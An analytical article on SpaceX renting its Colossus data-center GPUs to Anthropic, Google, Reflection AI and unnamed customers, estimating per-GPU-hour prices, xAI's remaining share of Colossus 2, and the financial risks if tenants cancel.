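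SpaceX has not disclosed which data center serves Google, according to the technology site tbreak. The hardware news site Wccftech says it is mainly Colossus 2, which is very likely because Anthropic has all of Colossus 1. Google apparently got its chips on time, since *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) includes it among the customers behind SpaceX's third-quarter AI revenue.

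Reflection AI, a startup that develops open-source models, is a much smaller tenant. It pays $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 for access to GB300s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute*. The chip type suggests that the capacity is at Colossus 2, and Wccftech also places the deal there. Wccftech says the contract ends in June 2029, but that allows only 36 payments, totaling $5.4 billion. Reaching the reported $6.3 billion would take 42 payments, through December 2029.

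There appears to be no public price for Cursor's use of Colossus, and since SpaceX bought the company it has been an internal user.

On SpaceX's August earnings call, finance chief Bret Johnsen said the company had sold another $6.7 billion of computing in the first weeks of July (SpaceX, 2026). The contracts cover six months and start ramping up in October. He didn't name the customers or the site.

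| Customer | Monthly payment | Period | Hardware | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 | about 325,000 GPUs | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | about 110,000 GPUs | Probably Colossus 2 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | From July 2026, probably to the end of 2029 | GB300s | Colossus 2 |
| Not named | $1.1 billion on average | Six months from October 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

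### What the tenants pay per chip

A month has about 730 hours, so Google's price works out to

$920 million ÷ (110,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = about $11.50 per GPU-hour.

Google is paying roughly two to four times what specialized cloud companies typically charged for Blackwell chips in 2025. Their typical rates were $2 to $3 an hour for an H100 and $3 to $6 for a Blackwell GPU, although list prices at the largest clouds could exceed $10. The gap with late-2026 prices is probably smaller, because demand has grown faster than supply.

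Besides GPUs, the price covers ordinary processors, memory and related components, according to The Next Web, and presumably networking, electricity, cooling and repairs. But these extras can't account for most of the price. Epoch AI's $9.1 billion estimate for the first 110,000-GPU cluster includes much of that equipment and comes to about $1.90 per GPU-hour over five years. With cooling and electrical losses, that cluster needs up to about 335 megawatts, or 3 kilowatts per GPU, so electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would add another 30 cents. Google therefore pays about five times the cost of the equipment and power, excluding interest and staff.

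Google is probably paying extra to get a very large block of chips quickly, with the right to leave early. Anthropic's price is lower:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = about $5.30 per GPU-hour.

Much of the difference comes from the older chips at Colossus 1. Per H100-equivalent, Anthropic pays about $3.30 an hour and Google about $4.50, assuming Google's chips are GB200s or GB300s. So Google pays nearly 40% more for the same theoretical computing speed. This fits Johnsen's statement that SpaceX was getting "increasingly favorable economics" with each agreement.

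When an analyst asked whether SpaceX could keep charging premium prices, Musk said production of memory chips was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. If he is right, rents should stay high until memory makers catch up. But he was also trying to persuade investors to pay for more data centers.

### How much of Colossus 2 xAI kept

No one has published a breakdown of Colossus 2 by user, but the contracts allow a rough estimate. According to Epoch AI, the site had about 440,000 GPUs in mid-June 2026. Epoch AI's early-December estimate of 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling, corresponds to about 580,000 GPUs.

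Reflection's payments would cover about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price, or about 25,000 at the price Anthropic pays for the same computing speed. The table uses 20,000. The unnamed customers' payments would cover about 130,000 GPUs at Google's price. These customers may be using another site, or their capacity may not have arrived yet, so the December estimate allows for between 0 and 130,000 GPUs for them.

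| Date | GPUs at Colossus 2 | Rented to other companies | Left for xAI and Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | 440,000 | 120,000 | 320,000 (73%) |
| Early October 2026 | 440,000 to 580,000 | 230,000 | 210,000 to 350,000 (48 to 60%) |
| Early December 2026 | 580,000 | 230,000 to 360,000 | 220,000 to 350,000 (38 to 60%) |

The total could also be wrong. SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate capacity across all its sites at the end of September. Subtracting Colossus 1's capacity leaves enough for at least 630,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, though some may not have been running. Using 630,000 as the total raises the lowest December share from 38% to 43%. The estimate also depends heavily on Fortune's figure for Anthropic.

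xAI can't use its whole share to train Grok, because it also needs GPUs to answer Grok's users, and Cursor needs some for its own products. Asked on the August call how SpaceX would divide its computing as it grew in 2027, Musk said "maybe 10%" would go to Grok training. Ten percent of September's 1.7 gigawatts would be 170 megawatts, not counting cooling, or about 85,000 GPUs, fewer than in the first Colossus 2 cluster. But if SpaceX reaches the 10 gigawatts Musk wants by the end of 2027, ten percent would be a gigawatt, so Grok could have far more computing than it has now even with a smaller share.

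Renting out Colossus doesn't seem to have left xAI short of chips for pretraining. Even 220,000 GPUs running for 90 days could do about three times the computation xAI used to train Grok 4. The rentals may still have slowed xAI's work, since the company trains several models at once and has been spending more on reinforcement learning.

### Why SpaceX rents out its chips

In its prospectus, SpaceX called the Anthropic deal a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure," as The Deep Dive reports. This explanation is convincing for Colossus 1, because xAI had moved its training to newer chips, its older chips were losing value, and Anthropic could use them immediately.

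The leftover-capacity explanation is less convincing for Google and Reflection. SpaceX signed the Google contract in June and had until the end of September to deliver, so at least some of that capacity may not have existed when it signed. Reflection gets GB300s, which a company renting out only leftovers would have kept for itself, because they are the newest chips at the site and the type xAI used to train Grok 4.5.

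Some critics think xAI couldn't make good use of what it had built. Wccftech reports that xAI was using only 11% of the available computing speed at Colossus 1, but doesn't make clear where the number comes from. The figure doesn't necessarily mean that 89% of the chips were idle. Meta's GPUs reached only about 40% of their peak speed even when they were busy training Llama 3. If the 11% is a comparable measure, xAI's problem was inefficient software, and adding more GPUs would have been an expensive way to solve it.

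Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, makes a commercial version of this argument, comparing SpaceX to a media company that licenses its shows to Netflix because it can't earn enough from them itself. SpaceX's accounts support the comparison. Its AI segment, which includes Grok and X's advertising and subscriptions, brought in about $0.8 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, less than Anthropic now pays SpaceX each month.

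Colossus 2 seems to have been technically usable despite weak demand for Grok. xAI trained Grok 4.5 and its successors there, and they came close to the best models. xAI's customers also have good reason to check that the machines work before paying billions of dollars for them.

The third explanation is that SpaceX has decided to become a cloud company. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls it a "neocloud," the industry's term for a company that specializes in renting out GPUs. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it expected to sign more such contracts, and it has since signed more. In the second quarter it spent $15.8 billion on AI computing. Bavto (2026) calculates that this was about thirteen times what it spent on rockets.

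Renting has also greatly improved SpaceX's results. Gerut reports that AI revenue nearly tripled in the third quarter, to $7.56 billion, and that SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion. At their full contract prices, Anthropic and Reflection would have paid $4.2 billion, or 56% of the AI revenue. Cursor, Google's early payments, Grok and X would account for most of the rest.

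SpaceX probably started by renting out older machines that xAI no longer needed, then began building for tenants because renting paid so well. Grok's low revenue made that choice easier. By August, Musk was telling investors he expected SpaceX to use far more of its computing for running models and renting to others than for training Grok.

### What happens if a tenant leaves

The advertised totals for the Anthropic and Google contracts add up to about $75 billion. But according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carry only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, probably because accountants generally don't count payments a customer can avoid by canceling.

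Constellation Research goes too far in calling the deals "non-binding," because both customers have to keep paying through their notice periods. If Google gave notice at the first opportunity, it would leave around the end of March 2027, after paying full price for about six months:

6 × $920 million = $5.5 billion.

That is about 60% of Epoch AI's $9.1 billion cost estimate for a cluster of that size. Johnsen told investors that SpaceX recovers its spending on new computing in less than a year. That is plausible at Google's price, since ten months of payments would cover the cost, but Google can leave after six months.

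Anthropic's departure would hurt SpaceX more. Anthropic's full third-quarter fee of $3.75 billion equals about a quarter of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter. The Next Web reports that a single unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter, when Anthropic was paying the reduced fee. If Anthropic left, SpaceX's lease payments to Valor would continue.

If one customer left while chips were scarce, SpaceX could probably find another quickly or use the machines for Grok. It would be more dangerous for several to leave at once, which is most likely when chips have become plentiful and rents have fallen. Google describes its deal as a bridge, and Anthropic is also getting computing capacity from other suppliers, including Amazon at its New Carlisle site. Both would have less reason to pay SpaceX's prices once they had enough capacity elsewhere.

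SpaceX can also use the 90-day clause. If rents keep rising, it could threaten to end a contract unless the customer pays more, or take the GPUs back to train Grok 5. Anthropic would then have three months to replace about 325,000 GPUs while its competitors were also looking for chips.
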